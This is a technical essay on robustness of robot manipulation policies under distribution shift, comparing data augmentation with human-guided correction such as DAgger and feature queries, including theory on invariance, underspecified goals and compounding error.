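# Data augmentation and human-guided adaptation for robustness under distribution shift

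## Distribution shift and the two remedies

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a machine-learning system's training data and those it encounters in use. It matters a great deal for systems that act, such as robots and self-driving cars, because a wrong output causes a physical action that changes what the system observes next. Designers can prepare for it through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples before the system goes into use. People can also use human-guided adaptation, which means waiting for failures and then giving the system information about them.

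### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a learned rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. For a robot arm, the observations are mostly camera images and the actions are small movements of the arm and gripper. A vision-language-action model is a large robot policy that also takes a written instruction. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) ended a rollout on one of their benchmarks when the robot succeeded, reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or used up 100 time steps. Robot rollouts are slow, so the counts tend to be small. With 50 rollouts and a true success rate near one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Gao and colleagues ran only five rollouts per condition on that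 benchmark, so one lucky grasp changes the measured success rate by 20 percentage points.

Most policies in this literature come from behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on demonstrations. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the recording pairs each observation o with the action a that the person took. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Behaviour cloning is appealing because demonstrations capture things that are hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

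Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training raises the expected total reward. This can produce behaviour better than any demonstrator's, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that the standard methods need very many interactions and struggle when rewards are rare or late. On a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene between attempts, and a bad action can break the hardware. Simulation avoids both problems but can require a great deal of computation. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) cites a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube from about 13,000 years of simulated experience, which took over 900 parallel workers months to generate.

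### Four ways to fail at fetching a mug

Suppose someone buys a factory-trained robot, tells it "get my mug", and watches it crash. The factory trained it on ceramic and metal mugs, but this mug is glass. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, which studies whether users can say which features of a scene matter. Glass could have caused the crash in several ways that call for different fixes.

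The shift may be only in appearance. The glass mug has the same size and shape as the ceramic ones, and the same motion would pick it up, but the image looks unlike anything in the training data. Changes in colour, lighting, background or camera position are also shifts in appearance, as are stray objects that aren't in the way. Such changes can still make a policy fail. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained an arm on 100 demonstrations that used only black objects. The policy succeeded in a little over half its trials with black objects and in none of 40 with recoloured ones. Broad pretraining doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language-action model on three tasks, and the model's success rate fell from 66.7% to 18.0% when irrelevant objects were added to the scene.

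Glass may also be slicker, heavier or easier to break than ceramic, in which case the grasp used for ceramic is wrong. This is a shift in geometry or dynamics. Gao and colleagues distinguish it from a shift in appearance by calling a change visual if the starting images differ and behavioural if an expert would act differently. A larger mug or a higher shelf is both. A change in mass or friction may not be visible in the image. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) adds the case of an object that moves during the rollout even though the robot has made no mistake, as when someone slides the mug along the counter while the arm is reaching for it.

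The robot can also fail with a familiar ceramic mug, even if nothing in the kitchen differs from the factory. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far left, it knocks the mug and turns it. The camera then shows the handle at an angle that no demonstration contains, because the people demonstrating didn't miss. The policy's next action is a worse guess, which leads to an observation even less like the demonstrations. This is compounding error, and several textbooks, including *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), classify it as "covariate shift". A policy can therefore copy the recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy itself reaches.

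The user's goal can also differ from the one the robot was trained for at the factory, even when the scene and the words stay the same. Peng and colleagues imagine an owner who considers the glass object a cup. For that owner, "my mug" means some other object, so a robot that competently delivers the glass one has done the wrong task.

To describe this last case, we need the notion of a feature, a describable property of a scene such as an object's colour or position (Peng and colleagues say "concept"). A feature is task-irrelevant if changing it should not alter the right action for this user's goal, and task-relevant otherwise. The mug's material is irrelevant to one owner and relevant to another, and a camera image cannot show which applies. In Kim and colleagues' robot trials, colour determined the right action on one arm, where the instruction named a blue cube and a red cube lay beside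 it, but the colour of the cup made no difference on the other arm.

Real failures mix these shifts, but some evidence suggests that the distinctions reflect real differences. Gao and colleagues checked whether models that did well on one kind of change also did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual changes but 0.02 between changes from different categories, so robustness to a new table colour hardly predicted robustness to a new object shape. Robustness to one change in the wording of instructions didn't predict robustness to another either (−0.07). The study covered few models, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

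### What each remedy does and costs

| Form | What happens | Stage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image edits | Software crops, shifts or recolours recorded images | Training | Very little computing |
| Generated scenes | A generative model redraws objects, surfaces or backgrounds in a recording | Between recording and training | Graphics processors |
| Domain randomization | A simulator varies textures, lighting, camera position or friction | Training in simulation | Building and tuning the simulator |
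| Action noise | Small disturbances push the robot off course, and the data gain the way back | Recording, or just before training | A demonstrator's time, or a model of the dynamics |
| New demonstrations | A person performs the task in the new setting | After a failure | A person, a robot and a prepared scene |
| Interventions | A person takes control during a rollout, and the recorded segment becomes training data | During supervised use | Continuous attention |
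| Answers about features | A person says or shows which properties matter | After a failure | A short exchange, plus software that can use the answer |
| Ratings | A person scores a rollout or picks the better of two | After rollouts | Little per rating, but many ratings |

The upper four rows are augmentation methods, which alter the training example and either leave the correct action unchanged or compute the new action by rule. The simplest methods work on pixels. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists random crops and shifts, cutout (blanking a patch of the image) and random convolution (passing the image through a filter with random weights). None of these can realistically change an object's material, such as turning a ceramic mug into a glass one.

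Generative models can augment recorded demonstrations by changing how the scene looks. In Kim and colleagues' method, a vision-language model captions the recorded video and changes one attribute in the caption, so that a black bowl becomes a red metal bowl. A video generator then redraws both camera views from the new caption and from edge maps, which outline everything in each frame. The vision-language model also rewrites the instruction to match. The recorded actions are reused unchanged, which is valid only if the edge maps preserve the scene's geometry. Computing time depends heavily on the method's design. Tandon and colleagues generate the new surroundings once per recording and project them into every camera view. Their method processed 30 minutes of four-camera recordings in 0.47 hours on eight H100 processors. RoboEngine, an earlier method that repeats segmentation and generation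 for each frame, took 8.14 hours on the same recordings.

Domain randomization starts from a simulator instead of a recording. It can vary friction as easily as texture, so it reaches some shifts in dynamics that image editing can't. But according to *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), designers have to tune the randomization for each task to keep the scenes physically plausible, and *AnchorDream* (2025) says that the randomization rarely covers real-world variation.

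Action noise is meant to reduce compounding error. One version disturbs the robot while a person is demonstrating, so the recording includes recoveries. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes another, called CCIL, which works without further help from a person. It learns a model of how the robot moves and computes actions that lead from unfamiliar states back to ones the demonstrator visited. These methods are less common than visual augmentation because actions depend on the robot's body and the physics of the task, and a wrong action label trains the robot to make the wrong movement.

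Data augmentation happens before the robot reaches the kitchen, so a designer has to decide in advance which features are safe to vary. If the owner considers glass objects to be cups rather than mugs, recordings edited to show glass mugs would train the wrong behaviour.

The human-guided forms give that decision to the user, or at least to someone who has seen the failure. That person's work differs considerably between forms. A demonstrator performs the whole task, whereas *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) classes interventions and physical corrections as more supervisory roles, in which the robot acts and the person watches for mistakes. The time spent watching is easy to overlook because the training data include only the seconds in which the person took over.

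Individual demonstrations are quick to record. Tandon and colleagues' three-task dataset holds 1,793 demonstrations in 9.16 hours, or about 18 seconds each. Covering many different scenes is the expensive part, as Kim and colleagues point out. DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations, took about 50 people 12 months to collect.

People can answer questions about features with a simple statement, such as "the material doesn't matter", or by moving things. In a feature trace, the person guides the robot's arm from a position where a property is strong to one where it is weak, for example from holding a mug right over a laptop to holding it well clear. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that some preferences can't be expressed by moving the robot, and proposes letting people rearrange the scene instead. The robot's motion stays fixed during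 the edit, so only the moved object can explain the change in what the person prefers.

Comparisons of these burdens are mostly guesswork. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assigns a cost of 10 to a robot executing a task, 20 to a preference question, 80 to a person doing the task, and 50, 100 or 200 to teaching a skill, depending on the teacher's experience. These values are assumptions for a simulation. Under them, if one lesson is enough, teaching the robot has a lower total cost than doing the task by hand from the first use with an experienced teacher, and from the third with a novice. If the robot needs a new lesson for every new mug, a novice doing the task by hand has a lower cost than teaching the robot.

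Test-time adaptation updates a model on data from the setting where it is running, without a person's help. It is the natural alternative to human guidance once a robot is in use.

### When a shift is novel

A novel shift is one that a policy's training data, including its augmented versions, did not cover, so whether a shift is novel depends on the policy. Glass mugs are novel for a policy whose data contain only ceramic and metal ones. If the factory had redrawn those recordings with glass mugs, the look of the glass mugs in the kitchen would not be novel, though their weight might still be.

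Papers often use "out-of-distribution" more loosely, to mean different from the recorded demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' augmented policy reached 47.5% on recoloured objects, where the policy without augmentation scored zero. However, the generated data already contained red, blue, green and white objects, so the result shows that augmentation can cover a shift someone anticipated, but not that it can cover a novel one. Tandon and colleagues likewise tested on a reflective steel table after generating recordings with varied work surfaces, so the table was probably only partly new to the augmented policy.

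Coverage is also hard to establish for large pretrained models, because their training datasets are so large that few people could say what they contain. Gao and colleagues work around this by recording new demonstrations of a base task in the test scene and making one change at a time from there. This makes it clear what changed, but it can't rule out that pretraining had already covered the change.

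### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether people can correct for shifts that augmentation misses, an experiment has to test both remedies on the same shift. A person who corrects the robot has seen the glass mug, but the designer who chose the augmentations beforehand had not, so part of any advantage for the person comes from knowing what went wrong. Giving the designer the same knowledge isolates the value of the method. Testing on a further change that neither remedy has covered, such as a glass mug of another shape, shows whether the correction taught the policy anything beyond the original mug.

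A fair comparison also requires both remedies to start from the same policy and receive comparable training. Tandon and colleagues kept training comparable in their main experiment. They replaced half of the real demonstrations with augmented ones while keeping the amount of data and the 30,000 training steps fixed, and success with distracting objects rose from 18.0% to 45.3%. Their comparison with RoboEngine (66.0% against 53.3%) is weaker, because their method trained on three times the original amount of data and RoboEngine on twice. They also trained only one policy per task and recipe, so some of either difference could be due to chance in training, and more rollouts of the same policies wouldn't show this.

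A comparison of the two remedies must count the human time each one takes. For human guidance, that includes time spent watching, resetting the scene and answering questions. Peng and colleagues define success partly by how few demonstrations the user must give, which leaves out the minutes the user spends judging features. For augmentation, human time includes giving the original demonstrations and the designer's hours of choosing and tuning variations, with computing listed separately. In the mug example, a fair test would start with two copies of one factory policy. The owner would spend an hour correcting one, a designer would spend an hour on augmentation for the other, and both policies would be tried on glass mugs that neither person had used.

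## Theory: what augmentation can and cannot teach

Data augmentation teaches a policy that certain changes to a scene should not affect the correct action, even if its recordings don't show this. The designer supplies this assumption by choosing which changes to make. Theory can show how much the assumption helps when it is true and how much harm it does when it is false for a particular user.

### The augmented objective

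Augmentation extends the behaviour-cloning loss by also averaging it over altered versions of each observation:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{g∼Q} [ −log π_θ(aᵢ | g·oᵢ) ]

In this formula, n is the number of recorded pairs, Σᵢ sums over them, and oᵢ and aᵢ are the observation and action in pair i. The policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ. A transformation, such as "recolour the mug blue", is written g, and g·oᵢ is the observation after that transformation. Q is the probability distribution from which the software draws transformations, and E_{g∼Q} is the average over those draws. The bracketed expression is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability on the altered observation.

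*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) writes this objective for a general loss function and shows that ordinary training with augmentation minimises it. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, applies one random transformation to each, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the results. On average, this adjustment is in the direction that reduces the full average loss, which never has to be computed, so the method works even if the set of transformations is infinite, as it is for rotations.

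The formula reuses the recorded action, which is only correct if the transformation doesn't change what the robot should do. Write a*(o) for the action that the user wants on observation o. The action-preservation condition is then

a*(g·o) = a*(o) for every observation o and every g that Q can draw.

Some transformations change the correct action in a known way. If the software mirrors the image, the arm should reach left instead of right. A rule can then compute the new action g·aᵢ, and the condition becomes a*(g·o) = g·a*(o).

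### Invariance and lower variance

A policy is invariant to a transformation if its output is the same before and after. The objective pushes a policy towards invariance. Suppose the software gives every mug a random new colour, regardless of the old one. Colour in the altered images then has no statistical connection with the recorded action. A policy that lets colour influence its output can only do worse on average, so the policy that minimises J ignores colour. A trained network may only approximate that policy, and Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, cite earlier work showing that augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance.

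Averaging also makes training less sensitive to which examples someone happened to record. Call the set of all versions of one example, such as one scene with the mug in every colour, its orbit. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes the input distribution in these terms, as a draw of an orbit followed by a draw of one version within it. For any function f of an example x, Chen and colleagues define the orbit average f̄(x) as the mean of f(g·x) over the transformations. They then assume that the altered data have exactly the same distribution as the original data. Under that assumption f̄ has the same mean as f, and the covariance splits into two parts:

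Cov f(X) = Cov f̄(X) + E_X Cov_g f(g·X)

Cov f̄(X) is the variation between scenes, and the last term is the variation within a scene as the colour changes, which averaging removes. This is useful when f is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which one example moves the policy's parameters. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the expected squared error of the learned parameters that is proportional to the gradient's total variance and inversely proportional to n. If colour accounted for 60% of that variance, augmentation would lower the bound by 60%, as much as recording two and a half times as many demonstrations would. Augmentation helps little if the gradient hardly changes with colour.

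This bound assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. The variance result is more general and holds even for irreversible transformations, such as cropping. The assumption about the distribution is more restrictive. It fails for a factory that recorded only black mugs, because recolouring produces images that the factory's distribution never contains. Chen and colleagues find that averaging then introduces a bias that depends on how far the altered data are from the original, and that augmentation may do more harm than good.

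However, that bias is measured against the original distribution, and a robot that will work in a kitchen full of blue mugs has to perform well on a different one. Lower variance explains why augmentation reduces the amount of training data needed, but we need a different argument to explain why it helps under distribution shift.

### Augmentation as a simulated change to the world

Ilse and colleagues offer a causal explanation, using the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, because the country where a photograph was taken affects both the animal and the landscape. The classifier can therefore use the landscape to predict the animal, and it fails on a cow in the desert.

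The direct way to break this link is an intervention: changing one thing in the world while leaving the rest alone, such as by taking cows to a desert and photographing them there. Augmentation is an easier substitute. If software randomly changes the colours of the landscape, those colours no longer predict the animal, and training no longer rewards the model for relying on them.

The substitute works under a condition that Ilse and colleagues call intervention-augmentation equivariance. Let h_d be the features that depend on the setting, such as landscape colours, and h_y the features that depend on the thing the classifier should predict, such as the animal's shape. Let f_X be the process that turns these features into an image. The condition is

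aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

where aug is the edit and do(h_d) means giving the setting's features new random values. In words, editing the photograph must produce the image that a camera would have captured if someone had changed the scene first. This is stricter than action preservation. A real glass mug shows the table through its side and distorts whatever is behind it. Software that paints a ceramic mug pale grey may preserve the right grasp, but the result doesn't simulate a glass mug.

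Ilse and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test digits, well below chance for a task with two labels. Random changes of hue and position raised this to 74.1%. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses shape alone can expect about 75% at best. Augmentation therefore recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to colour.

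Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* that if the true relation between input and outcome is invariant to the transformations, the augmented data have the same distribution as data from a corresponding intervention on the inputs. In a linear model where a hidden common cause distorts the relation between input and outcome, they show that augmentation reduces the distortion only if it varies spurious features, meaning features correlated with the hidden influence on the outcome. Otherwise the distortion stays the same. Even an augmentation that satisfies the invariance condition may therefore be useless against a given shift, so a designer needs some idea of which correlations are misleading.

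### Shifts outside the transformed set

The augmented objective depends on the policy's outputs only at the observations g·oᵢ. Two policies that agree on all of those observations have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere, so the data do not favour either. This coverage limit means that augmentation constrains a policy only on the altered observations it generates. For example, recolouring mugs in every hue provides no information about a taller mug. The policy's own mistakes can also compound and take it outside the set of generated observations.

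Networks generalise somewhat beyond their training examples, but the training objective doesn't determine how they extrapolate. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that the similarity between augmentation and test images strongly predicts the error.

Akbar and colleagues make the same point about robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case in a set of possible test settings. Nobody can prepare a model for arbitrary settings, so someone has to choose the set, and that choice encodes assumptions about the settings it will encounter. Choosing Q encodes the same kind of assumptions.

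### Erasing what the policy needs

Randomly varying a feature can make a task impossible to learn if the correct action depends on that feature. Suppose a robot can either "fetch" or "leave" a mug, and its owner wants it to fetch red mugs and leave blue ones. Half of the recordings show each case, and the images differ only in the mug's colour. Without augmentation, a policy can copy the recordings perfectly and reach a loss of zero. If the designer recolours every mug red or blue at random but keeps the recorded actions, half of the mugs of each colour go with "fetch" and half with "leave". The best policy then gives each action a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. More recordings won't help, because recolouring has removed the connection between colour and action.

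The designer can at least notice this problem from the high loss. But if all the original recordings show red mugs, every recoloured mug is labelled "fetch", the loss falls to zero, and the designer gets no warning. The robot then confidently fetches the blue mugs its owner wanted it to leave.

Augmentation can also erase useful information when the label stays correct. Ilse and colleagues compared their chosen augmentations with applying every augmentation on their list at once:

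| Images | Chosen augmentations | All augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Digits at four rotations | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On the pictures in the bottom row, random rotation alone caused a large drop. A rotated dog is still a dog, so the label stayed correct. But animals and people in pictures are usually upright, and Ilse and colleagues argue that the classifier had been using this orientation. They conclude that "label-preserving" does not adequately describe a good augmentation.

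This looks inconsistent with Akbar and colleagues, who advise using augmentation generously because it does no harm if the outcome is invariant to it. The difference arises because they prove this for a linear predictor with unlimited data, where the added noise never changes the combination of inputs that determines the outcome. Rotating a photograph changes nearly all of the pixels that the network reads, including those useful for prediction. I therefore trust the advice much more for linear models than for image networks.

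A partly wrong augmentation can still help. In a synthetic test with five misleading and five useful features, Ilse and colleagues found that adding noise to useful features raised the error. The error was still lower than without augmentation, provided they also added noise to at least three of the misleading features. Designers can therefore tolerate some mistakes, but adding transformations to cover more shifts also makes them more likely to include a change that matters to the user.

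### Two users with the same data

Sometimes no single choice of transformations suits two users, because they want different things. Peng and colleagues give an example from a simple navigation task, where the training instruction is to go to the goal. One possible user wants the agent to go to any goal, and another wants it to go only to goals of a particular colour.

Suppose every goal in the training data is red. Ana wants the robot to go to any goal, while Ben wants it to go only to red ones. Their demonstrations are identical. The robot then meets a blue goal. Ana wants the robot to go to it, but Ben wants the robot to stay where it is.

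A training method takes the data and returns a policy, perhaps with some randomness. Let p be the probability that this policy goes to the blue goal. The data are the same for both users, so p is too. The robot does what Ana wants with probability p and what Ben wants with probability 1 − p. The average success rate is therefore 50%, and the rate for at least one of them is 50% or less.

The calculation doesn't depend on the training method, so a larger network or a million more examples with red goals wouldn't change the result. Recolouring the goals pushes p towards 1, which is right for Ana but wrong for Ben. Test-time adaptation on unlabelled camera images can't help either, because a blue goal looks the same in both homes.

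*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) calls such data underspecified. It defines the ε-optimal set as all predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. Ana's and Ben's policies both belong to this set, and testing on more data from the same distribution can't separate them. Ordinary training still settles on one predictor, usually one that relies on the simplest or most salient feature, which can be dangerous. In one chest X-ray dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place as treatment. A standard classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients.

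The robot can tell Ana from Ben by asking one yes-or-no question about a case where their wishes differ. For example, it can point to the blue goal and ask whether it should go there. Lee and colleagues automate the search for such cases. They train a network with several outputs that all fit the training labels, while making the outputs' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting as independent of each other as possible. The method then requests labels for the images on which the outputs disagree most and keeps the most accurate output. On classification tasks where a misleading feature predicted the training label perfectly, this method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It needs unlabelled images from the new setting, so it can't prepare a robot for blue goals before images of them are available.

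### Ten features and ten answers

A real scene has many features besides colour. If each is either relevant or irrelevant, n features allow 2ⁿ possible sets of irrelevant ones. Ten features allow 1,024 sets, and ten correct yes-or-no answers, one per feature, identify the right set. Nine answers aren't always enough, because they have only 512 possible combinations.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use the same count to study which features cause an expert's actions. Their main example is a driving policy that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, but on the road the light only comes on after the policy has braked.

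To find the right features, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of the 2ⁿ feature sets, with the chosen set as an extra input. They then look for the right set either by asking an expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their total rewards. Asking the expert identified the true causes on two simulated control tasks but was ineffective on Atari games, where comparing rewards did improve performance. They suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

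The figure of ten answers also depends on the features being separable. In one of the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues mixed the state variables so that each number combined several features. After 20 expert queries, the average reward was −165, compared with −140 when the features were separate. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes learning causally separate features as difficult in practice and almost impossible without built-in biases. Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the features are already defined in software that can edit them.

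Whether one feature matters may also depend on another. For example, colour might matter for cups but not for mugs. Ten two-valued features describe 1,024 scenes, and in the extreme case, the right answer to "go or stay?" in one scene can't be inferred from the answers in the others. There would then be 2^1,024 possible rules, and the user might have to answer 1,024 questions. Ten answers are enough only under the assumption that each feature's relevance doesn't depend on the other features.

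An answer of "irrelevant" is also more useful than an answer of "relevant". If the owner says that a mug's material is irrelevant, software can change the material in existing demonstrations and reuse the actions. If the owner says that it is relevant, the software shouldn't reuse the actions, but it has no new ones to replace them. Ben's answer is enough to determine the robot's action because "stay" is the only alternative to "go", but an owner who wants a different grip for glass still has to demonstrate it.

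More feedback doesn't necessarily help if the questions are poorly chosen. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) cites experiments on three robot learning tasks in which systems misidentified what people valued even after many pairwise comparisons between rollouts. For example, if every rollout Ana and Ben compare has a red goal, a thousand comparisons won't reveal that they disagree about blue goals.

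### Information that needs no question

The two-users argument applies only to methods that have no data beyond the red-goal data. Many robot policies start with more, such as a large pretraining dataset, which may show that people who ask for an object usually accept it in any colour. If 95% of users are like Ana, a robot that always goes to the goal satisfies 95% of them, so asking can add at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 50 if users are evenly split. The value of asking therefore depends on how much users differ in ways the robot can't already predict.

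A designer can also use prior knowledge to decide which features to vary. Hardly anyone wants a robot to fetch a different mug because the kitchen light is on, so the designer can vary the lighting without consulting the owner. These priors are weakest for personal preferences, such as whether a glass object counts as a mug.

An instruction can also supply the missing fact. "Go to the red goal" and "go to any goal" distinguish Ben from Ana before the robot moves, if the policy has learned what the phrases mean. The information still comes from a person, but the robot doesn't have to ask for it. "Get my mug" is less specific, so a policy that follows it has to rely on its priors for the rest.

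Rewards are another source, as the Atari experiments show. The robot can try going to the blue goal and see whether its reward rises. But someone must first have defined a reward that differs between Ana and Ben, and a wrong guess must be tolerable. Such trial and error is reasonable in a video game, but much less so for a car learning whether to brake for a pedestrian or for a dashboard light.

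## Theory: what correcting a policy's own errors adds

The argument about Ana and Ben concerns what the user wants, but compounding error can make a robot fail even when everyone agrees on the goal. Recolouring the images doesn't address this because the problem is the gripper's position, not the scene's appearance. An expert can help by labelling the states that the policy reaches on its own. How much those labels help depends on how mistakes accumulate and whether the robot can recover from them.

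### How a 1% error rate grows

In a task of T = 100 steps, a policy that picks the wrong action in 1% of the states on the demonstrator's path would average one bad step per rollout if each mistake affected only that step and the robot then continued as before.

Now suppose the policy cannot recover once it leaves the path, so every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Step t is good only if the policy got all of the first t steps right, which has probability 0.99^t. Adding up 1 − 0.99^t over 100 steps gives 37.2 bad steps on average. For short tasks, the total grows roughly with the square of the length, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps it can spoil. A 10-step task has 0.53 bad steps on average, and a 20-step task has 1.97.

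Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a rollout under policy π, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. If π disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

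In the example, T²ε is 100, which is the maximum total cost of a 100-step rollout, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ross and colleagues cite problems where the extra cost does grow quadratically with T, so no proof can remove the square if ε is all we know about the policy.

### Labelling the states the policy reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it visited with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

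To see what this gains, let the policy take one wrong action and let the expert finish the task. Call the most this can add to the total cost u. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses rollouts in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. At t = 0 the expert takes every action, and at t = T the policy does. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with the policy's. Averaged over the task, that action is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most u. There are T such moves, so together they add at most uTε.

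The value of u depends on the mistake. If the gripper nudges a mug and the expert needs five extra steps to recover, u is 5. If the gripper knocks the mug off the counter at the start, every remaining step is lost and u is 100. The table uses ε = 1% throughout.

| Task length | Bad steps if the policy never recovers | Cloning bound, T²ε | Bound with u = 5 | Bound with u = T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
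| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

Labelling the states the policy visits therefore helps a lot on long tasks with recoverable mistakes. For mistakes that even the expert can't undo, the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because the two bounds measure ε on different states. A policy that errs 1% of the time on the demonstrator's path may err more often in the states its own mistakes lead to. DAgger's guarantee uses ε_N, the lowest error that any single policy in the chosen class achieves on all the states collected over N iterations. If that class is too simple to learn both the normal motion and the recoveries, ε_N might be 10%, and the bound with u = 5 rises to 50. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack, and requires a number of iterations that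 grows nearly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited rollouts per iteration.

In practice, far fewer iterations can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game from 25×19-pixel images, with a person supplying the correct steering. Extra laps of ordinary demonstration didn't improve the cloned controller, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 iterations of one lap each. At about 1,000 images per lap and five images per second, that's around 50 minutes of driving.

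A similar problem occurred in a Mario game, where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player never learned what to do when it was pressed up against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger added those situations to the dataset. The benefit was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, an earlier mistake can corrupt only one input, the guess at the previous letter, so errors are less able to compound.

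A person can also correct the policy by taking control instead of labelling. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such interventions as often more convenient on real robots. But once the person takes over, the robot soon returns to states that a good demonstrator would visit, so only the first few moments of the intervention directly address the policy's own mistakes.

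### Recording recoveries in advance

Augmentation addresses compounding error with action noise, which puts recoveries into the data before the policy runs. The best-known way to add this noise during a demonstration is DART, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptor* tunes the size of the noise to match the trained policy's errors. They think DAgger-style correction places a substantial burden on the supervisor and exposes the hardware to a policy that may still be bad.

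*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler version, with random noise of a fixed size and a single round of data collection. The dataset must store the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one the robot executed. It must also include some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise shifts the path systematically when the dynamics are nonlinear, and collecting more recordings with noise doesn't remove that shift.

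Under these rules, Zhang and colleagues argue that repeated queries to the expert are unnecessary if the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert reliably recovers from small disturbances. They reason that noise spreads the data furthest in the directions where disturbances grow most, which is also where the policy most needs to see corrections, so the expert doesn't always have to wait for the policy's mistakes to demonstrate the necessary recoveries. In a simulated running robot, enough random noise did about as well as the iterative methods. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than plain noise, which they attribute to bad rollouts by the learned policies and overly aggressive shaping of the noise.

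Adding jitter during demonstrations works for small errors around a good path. A policy that always stops five centimetres short of the mug has a large, systematic error, and a few millimetres of jitter will never produce that state. DAgger would reach it on the first rollout. Li and colleagues try to cover such cases with learned disturbances that push the robot towards the mistakes a policy would make. Their method matched or improved success rates on three real-robot tasks.

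CCIL computes its corrections from a learned model of the robot's motion, so they are only as accurate as that model. If the robot is 10 millimetres off course and the model is accurate to 1 millimetre, the computed action brings it most of the way back. If the model is off by 10 millimetres, the action may not help at all. CCIL should therefore suffice where motion is smooth and predictable, such as moving an empty gripper through the air. It is less suited to the moment of contact, when a tiny difference in position determines whether the mug tips over. A tipped mug may also need a new kind of grasp, which CCIL cannot produce because it can only return the robot to demonstrated states.

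### When ordinary cloning is enough

The T²ε bound is based on the error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bases its analysis on the number of demonstrations instead and finds that cloning is often better than the classical contrast suggests.

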